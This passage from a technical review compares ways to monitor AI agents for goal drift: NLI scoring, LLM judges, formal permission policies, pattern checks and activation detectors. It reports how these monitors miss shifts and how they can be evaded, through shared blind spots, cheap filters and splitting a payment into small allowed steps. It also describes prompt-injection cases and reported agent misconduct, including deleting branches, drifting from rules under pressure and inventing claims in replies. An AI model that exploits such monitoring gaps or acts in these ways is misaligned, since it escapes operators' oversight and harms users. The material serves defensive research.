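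score(c) = max E(k, c) − max C(k, c)

A claim's score is the strongest support for it in any chunk of the document minus the strongest contradiction in any chunk. An operator could use the original rules as the claims and an agent's summary as the document. In a made-up example, if the strongest support for a ban on exporting records has a probability of 0.90 and the strongest contradiction is 0.05, the ban scores 0.85. If the summary has dropped the ban, those values might be 0.04 and 0.06, for a score of −0.02. The method could therefore reveal a missing rule that would barely move the embedding of a long summary. The chunks need to be large enough to keep a rule together with its exceptions.

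### Commands

Entailment holds between statements that can be true or false, and a command such as "Ask a manager first" can't be true or false. Models have also had few commands to learn from. *A Supervised Approach To The Interpretation Of Imperative To-Do Lists* (2018) noted that commands are uncommon in standard English text collections and that researchers had seldom studied them.

Changing the form of a text can change an NLI model's output even when the meaning stays the same. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, NLI models gave an average similarity of only 0.27 to pairs such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris". An agent's notes often similarly shorten full instructions to fragments, which could cause false alarms.

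An operator can reduce the problem by turning both versions of a rule into full statements before comparing them, so that "Ask a manager first" becomes "The agent must ask a manager first". Fixed templates are safest for this, because a language model doing the rewriting may turn "should" into "must" in the new version and hide the change the monitor is meant to find.

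## Do LLM judges catch what cosine distance misses, and at what cost?

An LLM judge can read an instruction, the task history and a proposed action together, and apply a criterion written in ordinary language. Unlike an NLI model, it doesn't need commands rewritten as statements. In tests, judges have caught many errors that embeddings couldn't separate from correct text, with far fewer false alarms. But they miss many problems, and each verdict takes seconds.

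### What a judge receives

A judge is a general language model with a prompt, which usually contains the user's instruction, a record of what the agent has done, the action it proposes next, and a criterion for the verdict. The criterion in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is that an aligned action serves the user's instruction rather than somebody else's, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably count as a step towards the user's task. A slow or unsuccessful action can still be aligned.

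The last condition lets a judge deal with subtasks. The refund agent's message to a courier shares few words with its instruction, but the history may show that a customer wants a refund because a parcel never arrived. Conversely, a $400 refund sounds like the agent's normal work, but a judge can detect that it exceeds the limit and that the record contains no manager's approval, neither of which cosine distance takes into account.

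A judge's verdict still depends on the information it receives. If the record omits the manager's approval, the judge will probably flag an authorised refund, and if a summary has dropped the ban on exporting records, the judge cannot apply that ban.

### Embeddings, NLI and a judge on the same data

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested all three methods on the same data, though the task was to detect hallucinations, or answers that a source document doesn't support. The main detector combined the embedding distance between answer and document with an NLI score and a word-level comparison. For each dataset, Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of the hallucinations, then measured how many correct answers it flagged.

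| Dataset | Where the errors came from | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |

The artificial errors were easy to find because a swapped answer is about something else. They scored 0.49 on average, compared with 0.11 for correct answers. On HaluEval, incorrect answers averaged 0.33 and correct ones 0.30. A team that tested its detector only on swapped answers would have thought it was nearly perfect.

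Sinha then compared individual detectors on HaluEval. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Detector | Errors caught | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Ensemble of NLI models | 93.2% | 57% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67.0% | 7% | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, at the judge's detection rate | 67% | About 78% | 0.45 |

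Flagging fewer answers may partly explain the judge's low false positive rate, since it missed a third of the errors, but it isn't the main reason. At the same detection rate, embeddings flagged about 78% of the correct answers (last row), which is worse than flagging 67% of all answers at random. The judge's lead over the NLI ensemble is less certain because Sinha didn't match their detection rates, and a stricter threshold would have lowered the ensemble's false positive rate too.

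The test was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the judge's false positive rate is wide, from 3.4% to 13.7%. The test also used a cheap model and a short prompt that allowed only a one-word answer. A stronger model allowed to reason before answering might do better.

The reason embeddings fail on HaluEval also applies to goal shifts. A HaluEval error keeps the topic and style of a correct answer but changes a fact, and a reversed instruction keeps the original's wording but changes what it requires. The judge's 67% and 7% don't apply to goal shifts, because a hallucination judge can settle the question by checking a document, while a goal shift may depend on who approved a change or on what the agent did outside the text.

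Frias suggests using a judge to compare pairs of instructions, but only for the kinds of change the judge has been shown to catch. Frias did not test this idea. The closest evidence on rules comes from Sami and colleagues, whose best language models were far better than an NLI model at finding conflicts between policy clauses.

### Judging an agent's next action

To test judges on actions, Ning and colleagues recorded 558 runs of agents that operate a computer. Three people labelled each of 2,264 steps, of which 1,000 were misaligned. The agent followed a malicious instruction on the screen in 562 of these, caused harm by its own mistake in 210, and did something irrelevant to the task in 228. The researchers inserted some of the mistakes because natural ones are rare.

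Their detector, DeAction, checks each action before the agent carries it out. An LLM first decides whether the action is obviously part of the task. If it isn't, the LLM gets a second prompt to look for planted instructions, explain the action, predict its result and compare it with the user's aim. Ning and colleagues compared DeAction with two earlier methods, all running on GPT-5.1 Thinking.

| Method | How it judges an action | Precision | Recall | F1 |
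|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | Two stages, as above | 89.9% | 76.8% | 82.8% |
| Task Shield | Splits task and action into small instructions and compares them in pairs | 61.3% | 73.6% | 66.9% |
| InferAct | Infers a task from the agent's behaviour and compares it with the real one | 56.0% | 70.1% | 62.3% |

The model was the same, so the gap comes from the procedure. However, Ning and colleagues had to adapt the two older methods to screenshots, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. DeAction's results imply a false positive rate of about 7%, so most of its alarms would still be false where shifts are rare.

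DeAction caught 90% of the actions that followed malicious instructions, but it was weaker on shifts that happen without an attacker, catching 74% of the harmful mistakes and 68% of the irrelevant actions.

In live tests with three agents, DeAction cut the success rate of attacks from 32–60% to 2–6%, while success on ordinary tasks changed by −2.2 to +4.7 percentage points. Ordinary tasks were little affected partly because, when DeAction flags an action, it returns an explanation and has the agent try again instead of stopping it. A false alarm therefore usually delays a task rather than making it fail.

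### The user's request or the agent's purpose?

An action can serve a user's request and still be wrong for the agent. For example, if a customer asks a shop's refund agent to write a complaint to a different shop, the agent would be doing what the customer asked, but the task is unrelated to the job its own shop gave it.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* therefore gives the judge an Intent Profile, a structured summary of the agent's purpose, permitted work, tools, data and prohibitions. A language model extracts it from the organisation's policies, the agent's role description and the developer's configuration. When these conflict, they take precedence in that order.

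The researchers tested the profile on 887 synthetic interactions with 35 agents. The judge labelled each one benign, out of scope, abusive (a deliberate attempt to repurpose the agent) or malicious. With the raw policies and configuration, its average F1 across the four labels was 45%, only two points better than with no information about the agent. The profile raised it to 79%. F1 for out-of-scope requests rose from 8% to 76%, mostly because the judge stopped labelling them benign.

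The raw documents contained the information in the profile, so the gain came from organising it. The size of the gain may be specific to this benchmark, where language models wrote the policies and checked the samples. A second test avoided this problem by using more than 10,000 runs from AgentDojo, in which software checks whether an attack changed the simulated environment. GPT-4o was the judge throughout.

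| What the judge compared the run with | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the run itself | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| The agent's raw configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| The user's request (AlignmentCheck) | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| The Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% |

The profile-based judge produced the best ranking, but at the fixed threshold of 0.5, about 24% of its alarms were false, compared with about 4% for AlignmentCheck, an existing open-source monitor. A different threshold might narrow that gap. Only 97 of the runs contained no attack, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary work.

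Like any other reference, a profile has to stay current, or the judge will flag work that somebody has since authorised.

### One general judge or several narrow ones

A single judge may have too many things to check at once. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the work among separate judges, each with a narrow question, such as whether the agent followed its plan or called its tools correctly. In 59 research runs, experts had marked 281 errors of many kinds. Together, the narrow judges found 267 (95%), while one general judge found at most 154 (55%). The difference was largest for minor errors, where the narrow judges found 81% and the general judge less than 30%.

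Adding judges also raises the chance of a false alarm. If six judges each had a 5% false positive rate and erred independently, about 26% of harmless runs would trigger at least one alarm. Precision ranged from 0.88 for the judge of tool calls to 0.37 for the judge of plan quality. The judge of plan adherence, the closest to a goal-shift detector, found 89% of the relevant errors with a precision of 0.52. These precision figures are somewhat too low, because some of the alarms counted as false were real errors that the experts had overlooked.

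### A judge at the refund desk

Mohammadi (2026) used a simulated support desk in *trajectory-judge* to show that a high detection rate can be misleading. The correct procedure is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund the authorised amount and reply. Mohammadi copied correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility. Many of these faults leave the reply to the customer unchanged.

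One judge, based on a 14-billion-parameter model, read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. That looks like partial detection, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Mohammadi's measure makes this visible:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their matching correct runs flagged

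Δ was zero for all four types. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and no correct runs, so Δ was 1. But with only 100 correct runs, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, precision could then be as low as 0.55.

The step-checking judge did badly on a different fault. It caught only 9 of the 50 runs in which the agent's reply included an invented claim, such as that it had also cancelled a subscription. The test used four invented sentences, and the judge flagged one of them all 8 times but the other three only once in 42 runs. In 11 of its misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation but treated it as acceptable. A smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs in the test, including every correct one, so it would have looked like the best judge on detection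 rate alone. A team therefore needs to test each kind of goal shift separately and include matching harmless cases.

### Cases that judges miss

Real problems seem to be harder to find than planted ones. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), current Claude models looked for outdated statements in a software project's rules for coding agents. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found an average of 49.6% of the 47 real cases per run, and 80% of the planted errors. There were only eight false alarms across nine runs of three models.

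*Beyond Suspicious Steps* also reports many misses and few false alarms for R-Judge, an existing LLM judge. R-Judge flagged fewer than 1% of harmless runs, but its F1 on drift was only 28.6% or 32.3%, depending on the configuration.

A widely used judge decides which actions Claude Code, a coding agent, may take without asking its user. Anthropic built it after incidents such as an agent deleting remote branches of a codebase because it had misread an instruction. Anthropic's figures, reproduced in gu-log (2026), show that the judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from real traffic and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% on a stress test with deliberately ambiguous permissions, with a false positive rate of 19.8%. The stress test used targets close to the boundary of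 what the user had authorised, where a small change in a permission matters most.

The practical alternative to an LLM judge is often a person clicking "approve", and people do much worse. In a test that Hyrax describes, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the judge blocked 937 (89%). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, people's rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, while the judge's stayed flat. The judge's 11% miss rate is still high for actions that nobody can undo, and Willison objects to it while accepting that the judge is better than constant requests for approval.

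Sometimes an LLM judge notices a defect, but the system around it raises no alarm. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, and the automatic quality gate raised no alarm. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the customer's confirmation of an order. The scoring form had no category for either, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores anyway, and reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

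A form for goal shifts would need separate entries for intent, permissions and constraints, each connected to an alarm.

OpenAI has run a judge over tens of millions of its own coding agents' runs. IT Brief Australia reports that over five months the judge flagged every case that employees had reported, plus others they had not. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal shifts that both the judge and the employees missed.

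### Different runs, different prompts

The same judge can give different scores to the same run. Jia and colleagues scored each run five times and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.63 for plan quality to 0.93 for efficiency. More detailed scoring rules raised the lowest value to 0.81.

Repeating the judgement helps only if the errors vary between runs. Mohammadi's majority vote over three verdicts tripled the time, from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds per run, without a measurable gain. Of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, 32 were missed by all three verdicts. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, pooling the findings of three Sonnet 5.5 runs raised detection from 49.6% to 63.8%, but all nine runs missed the same 12 cases.

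A judge's prompt can affect its results more than chance does. Jia and colleagues' judge of plan quality found 33% of the errors with a generic prompt and 76% after automatic prompt optimisation. The Δ of Mohammadi's judge fell from 1 to 0.69 when it saw every step but was told to report only faults in the reply.

A software update can change a judge's results even when the prompt stays the same. After Mohammadi moved the reply-only judge to a newer version of the program that runs the model, the judge's flag rate on unchanged replies fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. An operator can keep the prompt and software version constant, and rerun the tests whenever either changes.

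### Blind spots shared with the agent

If the agent and the judge are the same model, a misunderstanding that causes the agent to make a mistake may also cause the judge to approve the result. Mohammadi used one model as both agent and judge in 60 runs. A rule checker found that the agent had stopped too early in 13 runs, but the judge flagged only 6 of them. The judge had caught 44 of 50 early stops that Mohammadi inserted by hand. Shared misunderstandings could explain the difference, but the agent's own early stops also looked different from the inserted ones.

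Direct tests of favouritism have given mixed results. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested whether judges were more lenient towards failed runs by agents from their own model family. Across six judging methods, the Qwen judge was harsher on its own family and GPT-5-mini showed no difference. With the simplest method, GPT-5-mini was 11 percentage points more lenient towards its own family, but that result was borderline and based on 56 failed runs.

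A judge from another developer is a sensible precaution, but different models can share a weakness. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists "argument blindness", in which a judge fails to detect that an agent has passed the wrong value to a tool. For the refund agent, that value could be $500 instead of $50.

### The price of judging every step

Estimates of the price per judged step differ more than 30-fold. *StepShield* (2026) estimates $0.0003 for a small model. DeAction costs $0.0107 with GPT-5.1 throughout, or $0.0037 when a smaller model does the first check and summarises the history. This 65% saving didn't reduce detection, but using the smaller model for the second stage cut F1 from 79.9% to 70.8%.

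The delay an LLM judge adds may matter more than its price. Judge calls take about 1 to 3 seconds in *MCAIR* (2026), and DeAction added 7.2 seconds to each step, a quarter of the total time. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) points out that a check written in ordinary code takes microseconds.

Long histories raise the price further because the judge rereads all the earlier steps at each new step. Over n steps, it reads n(n − 1)/2 earlier steps in total, or 4,950 for a 100-step run. If each earlier step is given as a 1,000-token screenshot, the history alone costs $6.19 at GPT-5.1's price of $1.25 per million input tokens. Ning and colleagues replaced each screenshot with a summary of about 41 tokens, and detection improved. Summaries of that length would reduce the cost of the history to $0.25. The judge should still receive the user's instruction in full, because summaries tend to lose prohibitions.

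### Judging only the flagged steps

Operators can save money by running a cheap filter first and sending only suspicious steps to the judge. If a judge call costs c and the filter passes on a share α of the steps, the average cost per step is

C = αc

In *StepShield*, a filter that searches for fixed text patterns left 25.8% of steps for the judge, which cut the cost by 74.2%. But the judge can only catch the shifts that reach it:

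detection = share of shifts passed on × share of those that the judge catches

The table uses the earlier example of 10 goal shifts in 10,000 steps. It compares the results when the filter sends 2,580 steps to the judge, assuming the judge catches 77% of the shifts in the steps it checks.

| Arrangement | Cost at $0.0003 | Cost at $0.0107 | Shifts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | $3.00 | $107 | 7.7 |
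| Filter passes on 80% of shifts | $0.77 | $28 | 6.2 |
| Filter chooses steps at random | $0.77 | $28 | 2.0 |
| Filter passes on no shifts | $0.77 | $28 | 0 |

The last row shows what would happen to small edits if the judge saw only the cases flagged by the drift monitor that Frias audited. That monitor never raised an alarm, so even a perfect judge would have caught nothing, and lowering the threshold would mostly send the judge faithful rewrites. With the cheaper judge, filtering cases this way would save the operator $2.23 but lose everything the judge would otherwise detect.

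Sinha proposes an embedding filter followed by an LLM judge as future work, but the HaluEval results suggest that this would work poorly on that benchmark. A threshold that passed 67% of the errors to the judge would also pass about 78% of the correct answers, so the filter would remove a larger share of the errors than of the correct answers. If the judge then caught 67% of the errors it received, the two stages together would catch about 45% of all errors.

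A filter works better when it clears only steps that are plainly harmless, as DeAction's first stage, itself an LLM, does. On a sample of the benchmark, the second stage alone caught 75.1% of misaligned actions in 13.1 seconds per step, and the two stages together caught the same share in 11.3 seconds. In live use, the first stage cleared 45% of actions. A second stage can still add misses by clearing misaligned actions that the first stage flagged. In the Claude Code figures from gu-log, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of real traffic and missed 6.6% of overeager actions. The full pipeline reduced false alarms to 0.4% but missed 17% of overeager actions.

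Software can find every change to the instruction by comparing the old and new text exactly, then send each one to the judge without a similarity filter. If the refund agent's instruction changed 20 times in 10,000 steps, judging every change would cost about 21 cents even at the higher price.

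## What can be checked without comparing texts?

Software can compare a tool name, an amount or a recipient exactly if an operator stores it as data instead of as part of a sentence. For example, it can tell that a refund limit of 50 is lower than one of 500 without an encoder, NLI model or LLM judge, however the instruction is worded. Many of an agent's permissions and constraints can be stored this way, but its purpose usually can't.

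### The refund agent's rules as a record

AWS describes a policy system for agents in which a rule covers who makes a request, what operation they want, which tool gateway the request targets, and any further conditions. An operator could use the conditions to set an amount, a recipient or an expiry date. The refund agent's instruction can be written as three rules in a similar form, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows.

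| Rule | Tool | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | issue_refund | Amount is at most 50 | Allow |
| 2 | issue_refund | Amount is over 50 and a manager has already approved it | Allow |
| 3 | export_records | Any | Forbid |

Each harmful version of the instruction changes at least one field.

| Change to the text | Change to the record |
|---|---|
| $50 becomes $500 | The limit in rules 1 and 2 rises from 50 to 500 |
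| "Ask before" becomes "tell after" | Rule 2 loses its approval condition |
| The last sentence disappears | Rule 3 disappears |
| "Do not" disappears | Rule 3 changes from "forbid" to "allow" |
| Faithful rewrite | None |

An exact comparison therefore flags all four harmful versions and ignores the rewrite, but only if the record matches the text. If a language model translates each new version of the instruction into a record, the two may not match, so it is safer to treat the record as the official version of the rules and let only authorised people edit it. Then, if a summary drops the ban on exports, the agent may attempt an export, but the software still blocks the call.

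### Telling a wider permission from a narrower one

An exact comparison finds every change to a record, including harmless ones such as a lower refund limit. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that also works out whether a change gives the agent more freedom. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion. Progent tests this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks.

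If the refund limit rises from $50 to $500, the change newly allows a $60 refund without approval, so it is an expansion. If the limit falls from $500 to $50, the change allows no new calls. Cosine distance is the same in both cases. Unlike the two-direction NLI test, the solver doesn't need to treat permissions and prohibitions differently. Narrowing a ban on deleting files to cover only system files allows new calls, so it is an expansion. Replacing one approved recipient with another is also an expansion, even though the agent can still write to only one person.

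In Progent, an LLM writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more during the task. Progent automatically applies updates that narrow the policy and holds those that expand it for approval. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, which includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack. The policy has to expand so that the agent can read those emails and post the summary. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this instruction leads the LLM to propose permission to send emails, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse it.

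Shi and colleagues tested Progent on the attacks in AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, without updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the LLM wrote before the agent had read any untrusted content. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make. On ASB, another attack benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

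### A policy for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, which also has an LLM write a policy for each task. The LLM receives the user's request and information that the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses, but not the contents of emails, where an attacker could plant instructions. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's actions against the policy.

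For example, suppose Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send an email only if it is from Alice, goes to a work address and has "urgent" in the subject line. The policy also forbids deleting emails. These conditions are exact, but they only approximate what Alice wants. They would block an urgent reply with a different subject line and could let through a reply to the wrong colleague.

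Tsai and Bagdasarian compared four policies on 20 office tasks. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities, and checked whether each policy stopped the agent from forwarding them when the user's task didn't call for it.

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
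| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |
| No changes to files or emails | 0 | Yes |

Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails. A fixed rule about forwarding could not have made that distinction. The test is small, with hand-written tasks and one planted request, so it is better evidence that the approach can work than of how often it works.

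### Finding violations with a text pattern

A simple search can test whether an agent has broken a specific rule, as can the list of annotated tool calls in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* and SAHOO's constraint checks. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) designed the rules in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* to be checked this way. One rule told a coding agent to send user data to an analytics system with the setting "anonymize=False", which keeps personal details. If the agent wrote "anonymize=True", it had broken the rule, but a drift monitor would probably miss the one-word difference.

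Each condition had ten runs of 12 coding tasks each. In some conditions, the code included comments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's tip to a legal warning. Saebo and colleagues also tested the opposite rules, such as one that required anonymised data, with comments in favour of keeping personal details.

Without pressure, GPT-5 mini never broke the rule against anonymising data, but it broke that rule almost every time when comments appealed to privacy. With a rule that favoured speed over security, the model's violation rate under pressure reached 100% by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any rule without pressure, but under pressure it also gave up rules that conflicted with privacy or security in two of the three experiments. Both models mostly kept the rules that protected those values. Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted away from privacy under pressure.

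A pattern can show that an agent broke its instruction, but not whether the operator should object. One of the rules told agents to write passwords into the code, and many operators would be glad if an agent refused.

Saebo and colleagues found the patterns more reliable than an LLM judge because the judge varied in how well it recognised intentional drift. The two methods are hard to compare directly, though, because the judge had to decide whether the agent clearly meant to break the rule. When GPT-5 mini left out required passwords without any pressure, the pattern counted violations while the judge mostly found no clear intent. Both results could be correct if the agent had made a mistake.

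Pattern matching can also give wrong results. In the security experiment, code counted as compliant if it contained a particular function call. A call inside a comment would pass even though it never runs, and an equivalent check under another name would fail.

### Comparing actions field by field

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, compare what an agent does with and without a suspect memory. They start two runs from the same point, remove the suspected harmful content from one stored memory in one of the runs, and let both continue. An LLM then turns the first action in each run into a record with fields for the tool, its arguments, the required calls, their order and the intended output. Exact string and pattern matching compares the records:

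action drift = tool differs OR arguments differ OR execution differs

"Execution" covers the required calls, their order and the output. Two runs differ in their arguments if one refunds $50 and the other $500. They differ in execution if the agent plans to check eligibility before the refund in one run and after it in the other.

Pan and colleagues chose matching over an LLM judge because the fixed format makes the comparison reproducible and much cheaper. But an LLM still has to extract the records, and matching may treat two descriptions of the same customer as different. A difference isn't necessarily harmful, so the researchers separately record whether cleaning the memory stops an attack, prevents a policy violation or lets a failed task succeed.

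Replaying runs is too slow for live monitoring, so Pan and colleagues use the replay results to train a detector that scores each memory before the agent acts. Its AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 across three benchmarks and three agents. On the hardest benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the detector caught 55% of the memories that caused drift at a 10% false positive rate. Only about 4% of the memories there caused drift, so about four in five alarms would be false. The exact comparison improves the training labels, but the deployed detector's predictions are still uncertain.

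### Separating rules from incidental details

Checking every value in a document causes false alarms because many values don't matter. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian et al., 2026) studies this problem in skills, which are written procedures that agents reuse. A skill can become outdated when the software it relies on changes. The paper's monitor, SkillGuard, labels a value "operational" if the procedure depends on it and "incidental" if it doesn't, then checks only the operational values. A version number is operational in a list of required packages but incidental in a comment. Similarly, "$50" would be operational in the refund agent's limit but incidental in a sample reply to a customer.

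Checks without this distinction had a false positive rate of 40%. SkillGuard raised no alarms in 599 harmless cases, so its false positive rate on similar cases is probably below 0.6%. The cases included 300 where only the formatting changed and 250 where values changed without affecting the procedure.

However, SkillGuard missed many real changes. On known changes, all its alarms were correct, but it caught only 24% to 76% of the changes, depending on which language model extracted the values. In a live test on 49 skills, it flagged 12 of the 22 that reviewers had found outdated. It also flagged two that the reviewers had classed as current, which a later review found to be outdated.

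These tests cover changes in an agent's surroundings, not in its goals, but the same approach could help a monitor ignore harmless edits to an instruction if the labels are right. In a separate check of 200 values, SkillGuard correctly identified 83% of the operational ones. A spending limit misclassified as an incidental detail would go unmonitored.

### What rules miss

In an example from Siu and colleagues, the same order to delete a file can be a legitimate clean-up or an attack. A record can include who gave the order, but it is harder to write a rule that checks the purpose. If the refund agent pays $40 to a customer who isn't due a refund, the payment can satisfy every rule in the record. If the agent talks customers out of refunds they are due, it makes no tool call for the rules to check. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks on text outputs and attacks that persuade an agent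 to favour one permitted product over another.

Tsai and Bagdasarian note that a policy is limited by how well its writer understands the user's preferences and social norms. People may not think to forbid an action until an agent takes it.

Conseca checks each action separately, so it can miss harm from a sequence of allowed steps, such as flooding an inbox one email at a time. The refund agent could pay out $500 without approval by issuing ten refunds of $50, though a limit on the total per order would stop this. AWS also supports rules that depend on earlier steps, such as allowing a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour. But these rules stop only the sequences that someone anticipated, and an agent could satisfy the transfer rule by looking up the wrong account before transferring money to it.

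**Mistakes in the rules.** *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the description allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. Comparing later versions with this rule wouldn't reveal the error, because the rule itself is wrong. An LLM can write the policies instead, but it can make similar mistakes.

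### Reading the model's internal states

Some detectors look for signs of a broken rule in the model's activations instead of its text or actions. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one called ELCD, which is meant for cases in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt and the model follows the user. ELCD reads the activations in the model's last layer after the model has written a response but before the user receives it. A small network takes the activations at the final token and their average over the whole response, and produces a score called energy, where high energy indicates a violation.

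The network learns from pairs of responses, one that complies with the system prompt (c) and one that violates it (v):

loss = max(0, 1 + E(c) − E(v))

The loss is zero only when the violating response, v, scores at least 1 higher than the compliant response, c. With energies of −4 for c and 0 for v, the loss is 0. With energies of −2 and −1.5, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the scores further apart. This training resembles contrastive training of encoders, but it separates responses by whether they obey the system prompt rather than by topic.

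Ma and colleagues tested ELCD on five open models. The table gives the false positive rate when the threshold catches 95% of violations.

| Model | Types of conflict seen in training | New types of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.7% | 18.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 35.1% | 45.0% |

False alarms increased for every model when the type of conflict was new. An operator would also need to train ELCD for each model, and couldn't use it with a model whose provider doesn't share activations.

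The tests used rules that a program can check, such as a required language, length limit or output format, and a program labelled the training responses. An operator can run the program directly for these rules and doesn't need ELCD. ELCD would be more useful for rules that no program can check, but Ma and colleagues didn't test it on those.
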